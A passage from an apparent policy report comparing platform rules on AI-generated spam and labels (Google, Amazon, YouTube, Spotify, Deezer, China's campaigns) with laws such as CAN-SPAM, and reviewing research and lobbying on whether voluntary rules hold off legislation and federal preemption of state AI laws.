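Because the AI Act excludes personal use, someone who makes a deepfake for private amusement and posts it on TikTok has to follow TikTok's label rule but not Article 50. A platform that only hosts the video doesn't count as a deployer either. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by listing prominent labels, and an easy way for users to flag AI content, among the measures that very large platforms can take against serious risks. The Commission can press platforms to adopt these measures, but this is much looser than India's rule, which requires platforms to ask users whether a post is AI-generated, check their answers and label the post.

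The code is also weak on uploads to platforms, where metadata most often disappears. It only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve the markings on files that users upload, while California will forbid large platforms from knowingly removing them. By 18 November 2026, 266 organizations had signed the code, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the section for AI providers, but TikTok and X were not on the list of signatories.

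## AI-generated spam

Labels do not limit the number of AI-made posts. AI-generated spam, often called "slop", is bulk material that people make cheaply with AI to earn money or attention. It includes web pages, books, videos and songs. *What's AI Slop?* (Solove, 2026) quotes the law professors Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, who define slop as AI output that takes little effort to make, burdens the people who receive it and tends to degrade the field it enters.

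In an early case, Neil Clarke, editor of the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, stopped taking submissions on 20 February 2023, when he was on course to receive as many machine-written stories as genuine ones. Each story was legal to write and send, and the harm came from having to sort thousands of them. Solove also quotes an estimate by Graphite, a digital marketing agency, that machines wrote under 2% of new English-language articles online before ChatGPT and about half by the fall of 2024. Such estimates rely on software that can only estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and many AI-written articles are not spam.

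Fraud is a separate matter, because deceiving people for money was illegal long before AI. In September 2024, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged a musician, Michael Smith, with taking more than $10 million in streaming royalties. They said he had used AI to make hundreds of thousands of songs and bots to play them. The alleged crime was the fake listening, and he could have kept the royalties if real people had played the songs.

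### Search results, books and videos

On 5 March 2024, Google announced and began applying a Search rule against "scaled content abuse". Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines this as generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating Search rankings and not helping users". An older rule covered automatically generated content, but the new one applies whether people, software or both produced the pages, partly because it had become hard to tell which. Offending sites rank lower or vanish from the results but stay online. If Google penalizes a site by hand, it notifies the owner, who can ask for reconsideration.

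Google expected its March changes to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 40%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google March 2024 Core Update* (2024), and in April it put the actual cut at 45%. Google measured the cut itself, using its own standard of quality. The figure also includes the effect of changes to its general ranking system, so it is weak evidence of what the spam rule alone achieved.

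Amazon acted earlier. On 6 September 2023, its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, began requiring publishers to tell it about AI-generated text, images and translations, but not about AI-assisted work (Gaudet, 2023). On 18 September it lowered its limit on new titles. Amazon said it had "not seen a spike in our publishing numbers" and was acting to prevent abuse. It confirmed to the Authors Guild (2023) that the new limit was three a day, or more than a thousand a year, with exceptions on request. Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day* reported that a looser limit already existed, but that Amazon would not tell The Guardian what it had been.

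YouTube's rule governs which channels can earn money. On 15 July 2025, YouTube renamed the policy from "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos. Its examples now include AI-generated content made from generic templates without the creator's own insights. A whole channel can lose its income over one set of offending videos, though the videos normally stay up. Reviewers cannot watch everything, so they may focus on a channel's main theme and its newest and most viewed videos.

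The 2025 date is misleading, because YouTube called the change minor and said such videos had been ineligible for payment "for years" (PPC Land, 2025). YouTube does not object to AI itself. It offers creators its own AI tools and told AdTech Today that channels using AI could still earn money (*YouTube Updates Monetization Policy to Address Inauthentic Content*). Six months later, chief executive Neal Mohan said fighting low-quality AI content was a top priority for 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026*, 2026), so the rule had evidently not solved the problem.

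### Facebook and the music services

Meta announced in July 2025 that Facebook would temporarily cut off income for accounts that repeatedly reposted other people's videos, photos or text, and would show all their posts to fewer people. It said it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spammy behavior or fake engagement in the first half of that year. The reposting rule targets copying, so it may well not cover newly generated AI pictures.

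Spotify has paid no royalties since early 2024 on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. This hurts anyone who uploads thousands of songs hoping each will earn a few cents, but also obscure human musicians. In September 2025, Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year and would add a filter to stop recommending such tracks.

The French music streaming service Deezer keeps fully AI-generated songs out of its recommendations. In November 2025 it was receiving about 50,000 of them a day, roughly a third of all new uploads, yet they made up only about 0.5% of listening. Their exclusion from recommendations may explain the low share, or few people may have wanted the songs anyway. Bandcamp went further in January 2026 and banned music made wholly or in substantial part by AI.

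These rules mostly reduce income or visibility and leave the material online, except for Amazon's limit, Bandcamp's ban and Spotify's removals. Such penalties suit the harm because people who make spam want money or views, and wrongly demoting a page does less damage than wrongly deleting it. Gao and colleagues found that rules on earnings from AI content were mostly on platforms for creative work and sharing knowledge. A legislature cannot easily copy these penalties, because governments do not rank search results or pay video makers.

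The table compares three of the companies' rules with two federal ones, on fake reviews and on commercial email.

| Element | Amazon (2023) | Google Search (2024) | YouTube (2025) | FTC fake-review rule (2024) | CAN-SPAM Act (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | New self-published titles | Many pages of little value to users | Mass-produced or repetitive videos | Fake reviews and testimonials | Commercial email |
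| Who bears the duty | The publisher | The site owner | The channel owner | Businesses that write, sell or buy reviews | The sender and the business it promotes |
| Trigger | More than three new titles in a day | Aim of manipulating rankings | Little variation between videos | A reviewer who does not exist or never used the product | Sending a message |
| Required action | Wait, or ask for an exception | Do not publish such pages | Vary the substance of each video | Do not create, sell or buy them | Use honest headers and subject lines; let people opt out |
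| Exemptions | Publishers with Amazon's permission | Bulk pages that help users | Shared intros and outros | Sites that merely host reviews | Most messages about an existing purchase or account |
| Enforcement | Amazon, by refusing more titles | Google, by demoting or delisting the site | YouTube, by ending payments | FTC, by fines of up to $53,088 per violation | FTC, states and internet providers, by fines and lawsuits |

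### What American agencies did

The Federal Trade Commission announced its rule on fake reviews on 14 August 2024, and it took effect on 21 October. It bans businesses from creating or promoting reviews that misrepresent who wrote them or what the reviewer experienced. Sidley's *U.S. FTC's New Rule on Fake and AI-Generated Reviews* (2024) lists AI-generated reviews among its targets, but Mintz's *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Generated Fake Reviews* (2024) notes that it has no AI-specific requirements. The FTC began work on the rule in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out. Fake reviews were already illegal as a deceptive practice, and the main change was that the FTC could now seek fines for them. The rule does not restrict websites that mass-produce low-quality but honest product guides with AI.

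The Federal Communications Commission's robocall ruling of 8 February 2024 comes closer to a law on spam. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires callers to get consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully. Even a truthful call can be illegal if the caller lacks consent. The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire probably sped up the ruling, but the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI calls two months earlier. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's readings of the 1991 law, so a judge could disagree about AI voices, though the word "artificial" makes that unlikely.

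The FTC is also considering rules for platforms that sell ads to impostors. Its existing rule against impersonating a government agency or business applies to the scammers themselves. On 24 September 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on extending it to platforms. In the notice, the FTC blames search engines, social media and online marketplaces for making money by optimizing ads "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate" (quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads*, 2026).

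Google told WSB-TV (2026) that it had caught over 99% of ads that broke its policies before anyone saw them. That percentage can only include violations Google eventually noticed. Google blocked or removed 5.1 billion ads in 2024, and 1% of a similar total would be about 50 million. FTC official Mufarrige told the station that such efforts were not enough.

Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* (2026) gives an example of Google failing to apply its own rule. Google's policy is to label ads from private passport services "Not a government website". When the nonprofit searched for "passport application", the top ad came from a private company, Gov+, and lacked the required label. The group supports regulation and ran only a few searches.

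Here a weak platform rule may well lead to a federal one, but the federal rule would cover fraud rather than bulk AI content, and the Gov+ ad did not need AI to mislead people. The rule may also take years. The FTC opened the process for the existing impersonation rule in December 2021 and adopted it in February 2024. At the same pace, a rule for platforms would arrive in late 2028.

### China's campaigns against "digital swill"

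On 12 February 2026, China's internet regulator announced a monthlong campaign whose targets included mass-produced AI content "characterized by confused logic, empty information, and high similarity" (Jiang, 2026, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*). By early March, officials had removed nearly 40,000 accounts and 708,000 posts, according to the OECD's *AI Algorithms Used for Content Suppression and Low-Quality Content Cleanup in China* (2026).

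WeChat, Douyin and the news app Toutiao then tightened their rules on AI content that replaces human creators, deleting posts in bulk and banning accounts, as the OECD's *Chinese Platforms Crack Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reported in April. The regulator began a four-month campaign on 30 April. The campaign's targets include "digital swill", or material with muddled logic, harmful values or distorted cultural narratives, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

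By 1 September, Chinese authorities had removed or penalized more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). In Shanghai alone, platforms removed 1.74 million posts in about a month, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). These totals include misinformation, impersonation and violent material, so they don't measure how much spam was removed. AI wrote the OECD summaries.

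Google's rule came 23 months before the first of these campaigns, and YouTube also objects to content that is too similar, but there is no sign that China borrowed from either company. Neither bans "harmful values", and the campaigns are temporary drives by a regulator, not a statute. The Chinese platforms announced their stricter rules after the first campaign had begun, so those rules look more like a response to official pressure than a model for it.

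### Bills that come near content farms

A content farm is a business that publishes large amounts of cheap material to earn advertising money. No American legislature appears to have passed a law on AI content farms as such, or come close. *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes state laws on provenance data, deepfakes and who owns AI output, none of which limits how much anyone may publish. A bill in Congress would require labels on AI content and chatbots (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency*, 2026). California passed another batch of AI bills in 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists employers, advertisers, large platforms and chatbot providers among the groups affected, but not content farms.

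A New York bill from February 2026 comes nearest to a law on AI-generated spam. It would require news organizations to label AI-generated content and have a person review it before publication, according to PYMNTS's *NY Bill Would Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Material in News Stories* (2026). Human review would hurt content farms, whose profits depend on not paying people to read what they publish. But the bill covers only news, and most spam isn't news. The free-market R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) calls the bill unworkable and constitutionally suspect, and argues that it would hurt the smallest news outlets most. The claim about small outlets is plausible, since a local paper has fewer editors than a national one.

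### Email spam got a law

Private rules also came early for junk email. In 1997, the internet engineer Paul Vixie began publishing the Realtime Blackhole List, a list of network addresses that sent spam or tolerated it. Mail servers could check incoming connections against the list and refuse mail from any address on it. Spamhaus and others later ran similar lists. The public had no vote on these lists, and a business listed by mistake had to persuade the operators to remove it.

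Nevada passed the first state law on spam the same year, and more than 30 states had one by 2003. California went furthest in September 2003, when it banned unsolicited commercial email to or from the state unless the recipient had agreed to it, starting on 1 January 2004. The federal CAN-SPAM Act, which President Bush signed on 16 December 2003, took effect the same day. It lets businesses email people without asking, as long as they are honest about who they are, give a postal address and stop when asked. The Act preempted state laws written specifically for commercial email, except for provisions against falsehood and deception, so California's consent rule never applied.

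The Act came about six years after Vixie's list and took a different approach, setting requirements for what a message must contain instead of blocking senders by reputation. Congress left filtering to the companies, and the Act does not affect whether a provider may lawfully refuse mail. Spam kept growing for several years afterward, and filters are the main reason people see little of it today. The Act also applies to commercial email that AI writes.

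### Why no similar law has followed

AI spam may have produced no law partly because it has no single victim. Women testified for Minnesota's nudification ban, but nobody can give comparable testimony about a dull AI-generated recipe page. However, the harm from email spam was spread just as thinly, and Congress still passed a law. That law had organized support because internet providers were paying to carry the spam and marketers preferred one mild national law to California's strict one. Marketers have no such reason to go to Congress about AI spam, because no state has passed a strict law on it.

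Free-speech law is a better explanation for the United States. Amazon can refuse a fourth book in one day, but a court would almost certainly stop a state from rationing publication that way. CAN-SPAM avoids this problem by regulating only commercial messages, and the robocall law protects people from calls they did not ask for, whereas a web page reaches only people who visit it. China has no comparable protection for speech, and its regulator acted. But the European Union allows more limits on speech than the United States does, and it too has regulated labels rather than volume.

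Companies also have their own reasons to fight spam. People may stop using a search engine that returns junk, and YouTube tells creators that they all earn less "when advertisers lose trust". But spam can benefit platforms, which limits their interest in removing it. Fake followers made them look popular, and a mass-produced video that people keep watching brings in money if ads run beside it. The FTC's complaint about scam ads is that platforms earn from them whether or not the advertiser is honest.

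The remaining possibility is that the rules work well enough to make a law unnecessary, but the evidence for this is thin. Google, Meta, Spotify and Deezer produced the figures themselves, and counts of removed tracks or penalized accounts do not show how much spam is left. No outside researchers seem to have tested these rules the way Li's group tested X's reporting forms. The gap between AI tracks' share of uploads and their share of listening on Deezer is the best sign that ranking rules can contain spam, but it comes from one music service.

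Google's rule was 33 months old in December 2026. Congress passed a law on sexual deepfakes more than seven years after Reddit banned them, and one on email spam about six years after the first email blocklist. The lack of a law on AI spam could therefore still turn out to be a delay.

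## Whether voluntary rules hold off legislation

Platforms have rules on AI spam and no law covers it, but the missing law could have other causes. Researchers have tested the effect of voluntary rules more directly in other industries, by telling people what companies had promised and measuring whether they still wanted a law.

### Experiments on packaging and eggs

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental laws. Audubon, the bird conservation group, helped the researchers reach the activists. In the title, "preempt" means to hold off a law by acting voluntarily.

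In Malhotra (2019), participants first said how strongly they supported a strict measure, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. The researchers then described a voluntary program and asked again. The program was either deep (70% recycled content in the packaging) or shallow (30%), and either every company in the industry joined or only half did.

Modest programs reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups. The researchers also simulated political contests over the measures. The side that wanted regulation won 68% of contests when there was no voluntary program, 16% when every company joined a shallow program, and 4% when every company joined a deep one. The shallow program therefore had about four-fifths of the deep one's effect. Programs that only half the industry joined made little difference. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing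 may be effective".

It is less clear how strictly the result depends on full participation. In their working paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported the effect "only when nearly all companies" joined. In the published version, they claimed only that the effect was strongest when all of them did. Comparing 50% participation with 100% also can't show what happens at 80%.

The experiments probably overstate the effect of a real promise. The researchers told participants how many companies had joined the program and what those companies would do. Voters rarely know either fact about a platform rule, and they may also hear that the company isn't enforcing it. The simulated contests exaggerate the effect too, since a moderate shift in opinion can change the winner in many close contests at once.

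In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), Dana and Nadler describe two studies of how people responded when companies adopted contested practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. A company's announcement might persuade people that the private sector had the problem in hand, or it might alert them to the problem for the first time. The results suggested that announcements can increase support for a law rather than reduce it, although the effect depended on a person's politics. Dana and Nadler advise legislators to publicize corporate endorsements.

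The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the companies' programs, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the same practice the companies had adopted. If that difference explains the results, a platform rule could help a law that copies it but hinder one that goes further.

### Why a company waits and a regulator lets it

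Besides public opinion, a regulator's hope that the company will act first could also cause delay, as it does in the mathematical model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015).

At any moment, the company can regulate itself or the regulator can impose a rule, and either step ends the game. Until then nothing changes, which is the best outcome for the company and the worst for the regulator. Both prefer self-regulation to a public rule, because a public rule brings inspections and paperwork.

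If the company could not regulate itself, the regulator would impose a rule at once, provided the benefit exceeded the cost of running it. If the company could regulate itself, a regulator who expected it to act soon would wait, to save that cost. But a company that expected the regulator to wait would do nothing, and a regulator who expected the company to do nothing would act. The only stable result is that both act at random times, each at a rate that makes the other indifferent between acting and waiting.

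To work out those rates, suppose that a regulated company is worth *s* a year to the regulator and that running a public rule costs her *q* a year. Self-regulation costs the company *c* a year, and a public rule costs it an extra *k*. The interest rate is *r*.

- **The regulator.** Each year of waiting costs her *s* − *q*, the net benefit of a public rule. If the company then acts, she saves *q* a year forever, which is worth *q*/*r*. She is indifferent when the company's yearly rate of acting is *r*(*s* − *q*)/*q*.
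- **The company.** Each year of waiting saves it *c*. If the regulator then acts, it loses an extra *k* a year forever, worth *k*/*r*. It is indifferent when the regulator's yearly rate of acting is *rc*/*k*.

In an example with invented numbers, the interest rate is 5%, *s* = 10, *q* = 2, *c* = 4 and *k* = 2. The company acts at a rate of 0.2 a year and the regulator at 0.1. The average wait until one of them acts is 3.3 years, and the company goes first two times out of three. If the public rule costs twice as much to run (*q* = 4), the regulator is more willing to wait, and the company takes advantage of this by slowing its rate to 0.075. The average wait rises to 5.7 years, and the game ends in a public rule 57% of the time.

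In their published version, Egorov and Harstad (2017) conclude that the option to self-regulate "saves on administrative costs, but also leads to delays". The regulator gains nothing overall, because the harm from delay cancels out the savings. The company is better off, and activists who want the problem fixed are worse off.

The delay in this model comes before the company adopts its rule. Once it does, the regulator has everything she wanted and passes no law. But a platform can loosen a rule or stop enforcing it, as X has done with several. A regulator who knows this has less reason to wait and more reason to legislate after the rule appears. Unlike the model's regulator, Congress also cannot act at any moment.

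*Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron 2014) models a situation closer to that of the platforms. In this model, some policies survive because the lawmakers who could change them cannot agree on a replacement. A company regulates itself just enough to reach the edge of the range of such policies, which prevents a law at the lowest cost. Lobbying can substitute for self-regulation, but it becomes more expensive when activists make voters care more about the issue, so the company then lobbies less and regulates itself more.

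Twitter's record on bots fits this fairly well. It lobbied against California's bot bill in 2018, when it had no rule requiring bots to identify themselves, and adopted one only in 2020. But one company and one bill are weak evidence, and California passed its law before Twitter adopted its rule.

Users have little power to speed up the process. Egorov and Harstad (2018) argue in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective* that boycotts work best in competitive industries, where customers can easily switch. In concentrated industries, boycotts are rare and the regulator is more likely to settle the matter. Platforms seem closer to the concentrated case, because leaving a large social network means leaving the people on it.

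### Films, games, cigarettes and hate speech

In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie looked for patterns in older industries and earlier internet disputes. They chose cases that seemed instructive, so the results can't give a success rate for self-regulation.

| Industry | Threat | Voluntary rule | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| American films, 1920s and 1930s | Over 100 bills in 44 states | A code on content, later with $25,000 fines | No federal censorship law, but some states went on censoring |
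| Video games, 1994 | A Senate bill for a government ratings commission | Age ratings, with fines of up to $1 million | Dropped the federal bill |
| Cigarette ads, 1960s | Health warnings and a possible ban | Advice not to sponsor programs for the young | Banned broadcast ads, which ended in 1971 |
| Online auctions, 1999 | Federal and local fraud investigations | eBay's checks on users and penalties for fake bids | No intrusive new rules for eBay |
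| Hate speech online in Europe, 2016 | Binding EU legislation | A code promising faster review of reported posts | Proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020 |

Cusumano and colleagues conclude that companies regulate themselves seriously when a law is a credible threat and the cost is bearable. Coalitions usually do better than single companies, because no member has to fear that a rival will gain by staying out. eBay was an exception because it dominated online auctions and did not need partners.

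The film code is the best example of voluntary rules holding off legislation, though it took a long time to work. Producers mostly ignored the industry's first guidelines and complied only after a Catholic group threatened boycotts and the trade body began to levy fines. New censorship laws were a real threat because the Supreme Court had upheld a state film censorship law in 1915. The code prevented new laws but did not remove old ones such as New York's, which lasted until the Court struck it down in 1965.

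A voluntary rule can help defeat a law in court after it passes. California banned the sale of violent video games to minors in 2005, eleven years after the industry promised to rate them. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 2011, partly because the ratings system already did much of what the law was meant to do. Judge Mendez reasoned similarly against California's election deepfake law, citing Community Notes as a less restrictive alternative.

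Tobacco companies did much less. Their trade body's advice barely changed the advertising, and the average teenager still saw more than 100 cigarette ads a month. When a ban looked close, the companies offered to stop broadcast advertising in return for immunity from antitrust law. Congress banned the ads anyway, though the weak voluntary rule may have helped the companies delay a law for some of the 1960s.

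The European hate speech code is the clearest case of voluntary rules delaying legislation. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed it in May 2016, and some of them later wrote rules on AI. By June 2020, signatories were assessing 90% of reported posts within 24 hours and removing 71% of the content they judged illegal, up from 28% in 2016. According to Cusumano and colleagues, the code at first appeared to encourage the European Commission to back away from binding legislation. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act four and a half years after the companies signed. The code did not prevent Germany from passing its own law, which took effect in January 2018.

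The companies' own measures have lasted in one area, the detection of sexual abuse images of children. Since 2009, Microsoft's PhotoDNA software has let platforms recognize known images. Cusumano and colleagues write that companies adopted it partly because they feared a law that would force them to screen uploads. American law still requires companies to report such images when they find them but not to search for them. Cooperation was easier here than it would be for AI spam because the material was already illegal and almost nobody defended it.

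### What companies have told lawmakers about AI

Lobbying records can't settle whether companies use their AI rules to hold off laws. American lobbyists must report which bills they work on and how much their clients spend, but not which side they take or what they argue. Testimony, letters and public endorsements are more useful.

Facebook's ban on deepfakes, announced two days before its policy chief testified to Congress, is the most suggestive case of a platform rule holding off legislation. xAI has cited its own rule in opposing Minnesota's nudification ban, but it did so in court, after the ban had passed. Lawmakers have been more likely to cite company rules as failures. California's Senate staff did so in 2018 when they wrote about fake followers, as did supporters of Minnesota's ban when they described how easy the apps were to find. If a platform rule had delayed those bills, we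 would expect legislators to have praised it.

Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap endorsed the Take It Down Act before Congress passed it, and the House approved it by 409 votes to 2. These companies already ran reporting forms for intimate images, so the Act turned a voluntary practice into a duty with a deadline. Their support is hard to reconcile with a strategy of delaying legislation, at least by 2025. It does not rule out earlier delay, since Congress held no vote on a narrow bill about fake sexual images in 2018 or 2019.

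Support for a law can also be self-interested. Dana and Nadler mention an economic theory that a company may adopt strict standards to prompt tougher regulation, which raises its rivals' costs. A 48-hour removal deadline is a smaller burden for Meta, with its thousands of moderators, than for a small forum. The endorsements are equally consistent with that motive and with a sincere wish to help victims.

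Companies behaved similarly over provenance data. In 2024, California considered AB 3211, which would have required AI companies to mark images, video and audio, and required large platforms to label them. A software trade group opposed it that spring as unworkable. After amendments, OpenAI wrote to its sponsor, Buffy Wicks, in support, and Adobe and Microsoft also backed it. All three belonged to C2PA, the group behind the main provenance standard, so the bill would have required much of what they had already agreed to do. Because of the legislature's calendar, it never reached a final vote in the state Senate, but California enacted narrower platform duties in Wicks's AB 853 a year later.

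Microsoft went furthest in proposing laws. In a July 2024 paper, it asked Congress for a "deepfake fraud statute", a requirement that AI companies use provenance tools, and updated state and federal laws on sexual images to cover AI-made ones. The paper doesn't show that any legislature used Microsoft's wording. Microsoft is an unlikely source for the Take It Down Act, which took most of its wording from older statutes.

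A 2024 accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections is the closest AI equivalent to the shallow program that everyone joins in Malhotra's experiment. Twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed it in Munich on 16 February. They promised to work on detecting and labeling deceptive AI content and to respond to it quickly, but not to ban it. More than a dozen American states passed laws on political deepfakes that year, while bills in Congress stalled. Any effect the accord had on demand for legislation was too small to stop those states.

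### Did nearly all companies join?

The Munich accord failed to hold off state laws despite wide participation, so participation is worth checking for the other harms too. The broadest survey, by Gao and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of platforms had explicit rules on AI content. That share is closer to the half-hearted industry in Malhotra's experiment than to the unanimous one. But the survey counts every platform equally, and nearly all of the largest platforms, which carry most of the posts, had rules.

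| Harm | Who had a rule | Did nearly all join? | Laws by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Most large platforms, after the first bans in 2018 | Among large platforms, but not sites devoted to such images | Many states from 2019; Congress in 2025 |
| Nudification tools | OpenAI, xAI and Google Play; ad bans at Google and Meta | No; many toolmakers existed to make such images | Minnesota and the EU |
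| Political deepfakes in posts | Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok | Nearly, among large platforms, until X loosened its rules | 31 states by June; none federal |
| AI in political ads | Google and Meta | No; their rules do not cover broadcast television | 28 states with disclosure laws by June |
| Undisclosed bots | Twitter; Meta only where a law requires it | No | California first, then chatbot laws in several states and the EU |
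| Labels on AI posts | TikTok, YouTube and Meta; 18 of 40 platforms in the survey | No | China, India, the EU and California |
| AI spam | Google, Amazon, YouTube and some music services, all with different rules | No common rule | None in the United States or the EU that limits volume |

Political deepfakes have many laws and AI spam has few, the opposite of the pattern expected if wide participation in voluntary rules held off legislation. Seven harms are too few for a firm conclusion, and free-speech law may explain why spam has few laws. Public pressure may also produce both wide participation and laws, so the harms with the most rules may have the most laws whatever effect the rules have.

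Malhotra's result may also not apply to platforms because they mostly distribute what other people make. The packaging companies in the experiment caused the problem themselves, so it would shrink if they all changed. But if every large social network banned sexual deepfakes, the images would still appear on sites like MrDeepfakes, and the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire went out by telephone. Even a promise from all the platforms would therefore address only part of the harm, and legislators who hear from victims will know it. AI spam in search results is an exception, more like eBay in 1999, because Google controls so much of the traffic that its rule alone could have a large effect.

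### The campaign to displace state laws

Companies whose voluntary commitments did not hold off state laws have asked the federal government to override those laws. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, hundreds of which were then under consideration, and proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. This is the most explicit offer by an AI company to trade a voluntary arrangement for freedom from legislation. The offer concerned AI models in general and did not include platform rules on deepfakes or spam.

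Congress first tried to block state AI laws in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. Senators negotiated a shorter version with exceptions for child safety, but Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support, saying it could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The Senate then removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Tennessee had passed a law against AI imitations of people's voices the year before, so concern about harms that platforms had promised to control helped defeat the proposal. Supporters tried again that autumn, through the annual defense bill, and failed.

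They also spent money on elections. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and favored one national framework over separate state laws. In Baron's model, lobbying is an alternative to self-regulation, and the fund's size suggests that some in the industry had come to see lobbying as the better investment.

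On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding. It did not itself cancel any state law, but in it Trump asked for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws except those protecting children. The Justice Department's statement against Minnesota's nudification ban in August 2026 fits this policy.

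The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed every federal move of this kind since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Its claim about agencies is broader than the usual legal rule, under which an agency's regulation can displace state law if Congress gave the agency that power. The dispute is over whether Congress has given any agency that power over AI.

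The most serious bill so far appeared on 4 June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Besides preempting state laws, it would write existing federal AI programs into law, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft is 269 pages long and would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

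Unlike the 2025 proposal, the draft offered something in return for the freeze by requiring the largest developers to accept outside checks. But House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times, which also listed labor unions and consumer advocates among the draft's critics. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

CAN-SPAM, which displaced California's stricter law on email, is an encouraging precedent for the bill's supporters. But by 2026 dozens of states, not just one, had AI laws, and legislators of both parties had voted for them. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a federal law, but also adds a constituency that will object to Congress passing one.

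Congress had not displaced state AI laws by early December 2026. The Democrats who will control both chambers from January are unlikely to do so unless they get substantial federal duties in exchange. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

Such a standard may not mainly target the harms that platforms have rules on. Tech Times describes the June draft as freezing state laws on AI development. That description probably doesn't cover a law against posting a fake nude, but it could well cover California's requirement that AI generators mark their output. Minnesota's nudification ban is harder to classify because it regulates what a tool may do, not how the underlying model is trained. If a freeze did cover a state law, the companies' own rules would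 be most of what remained for three years.
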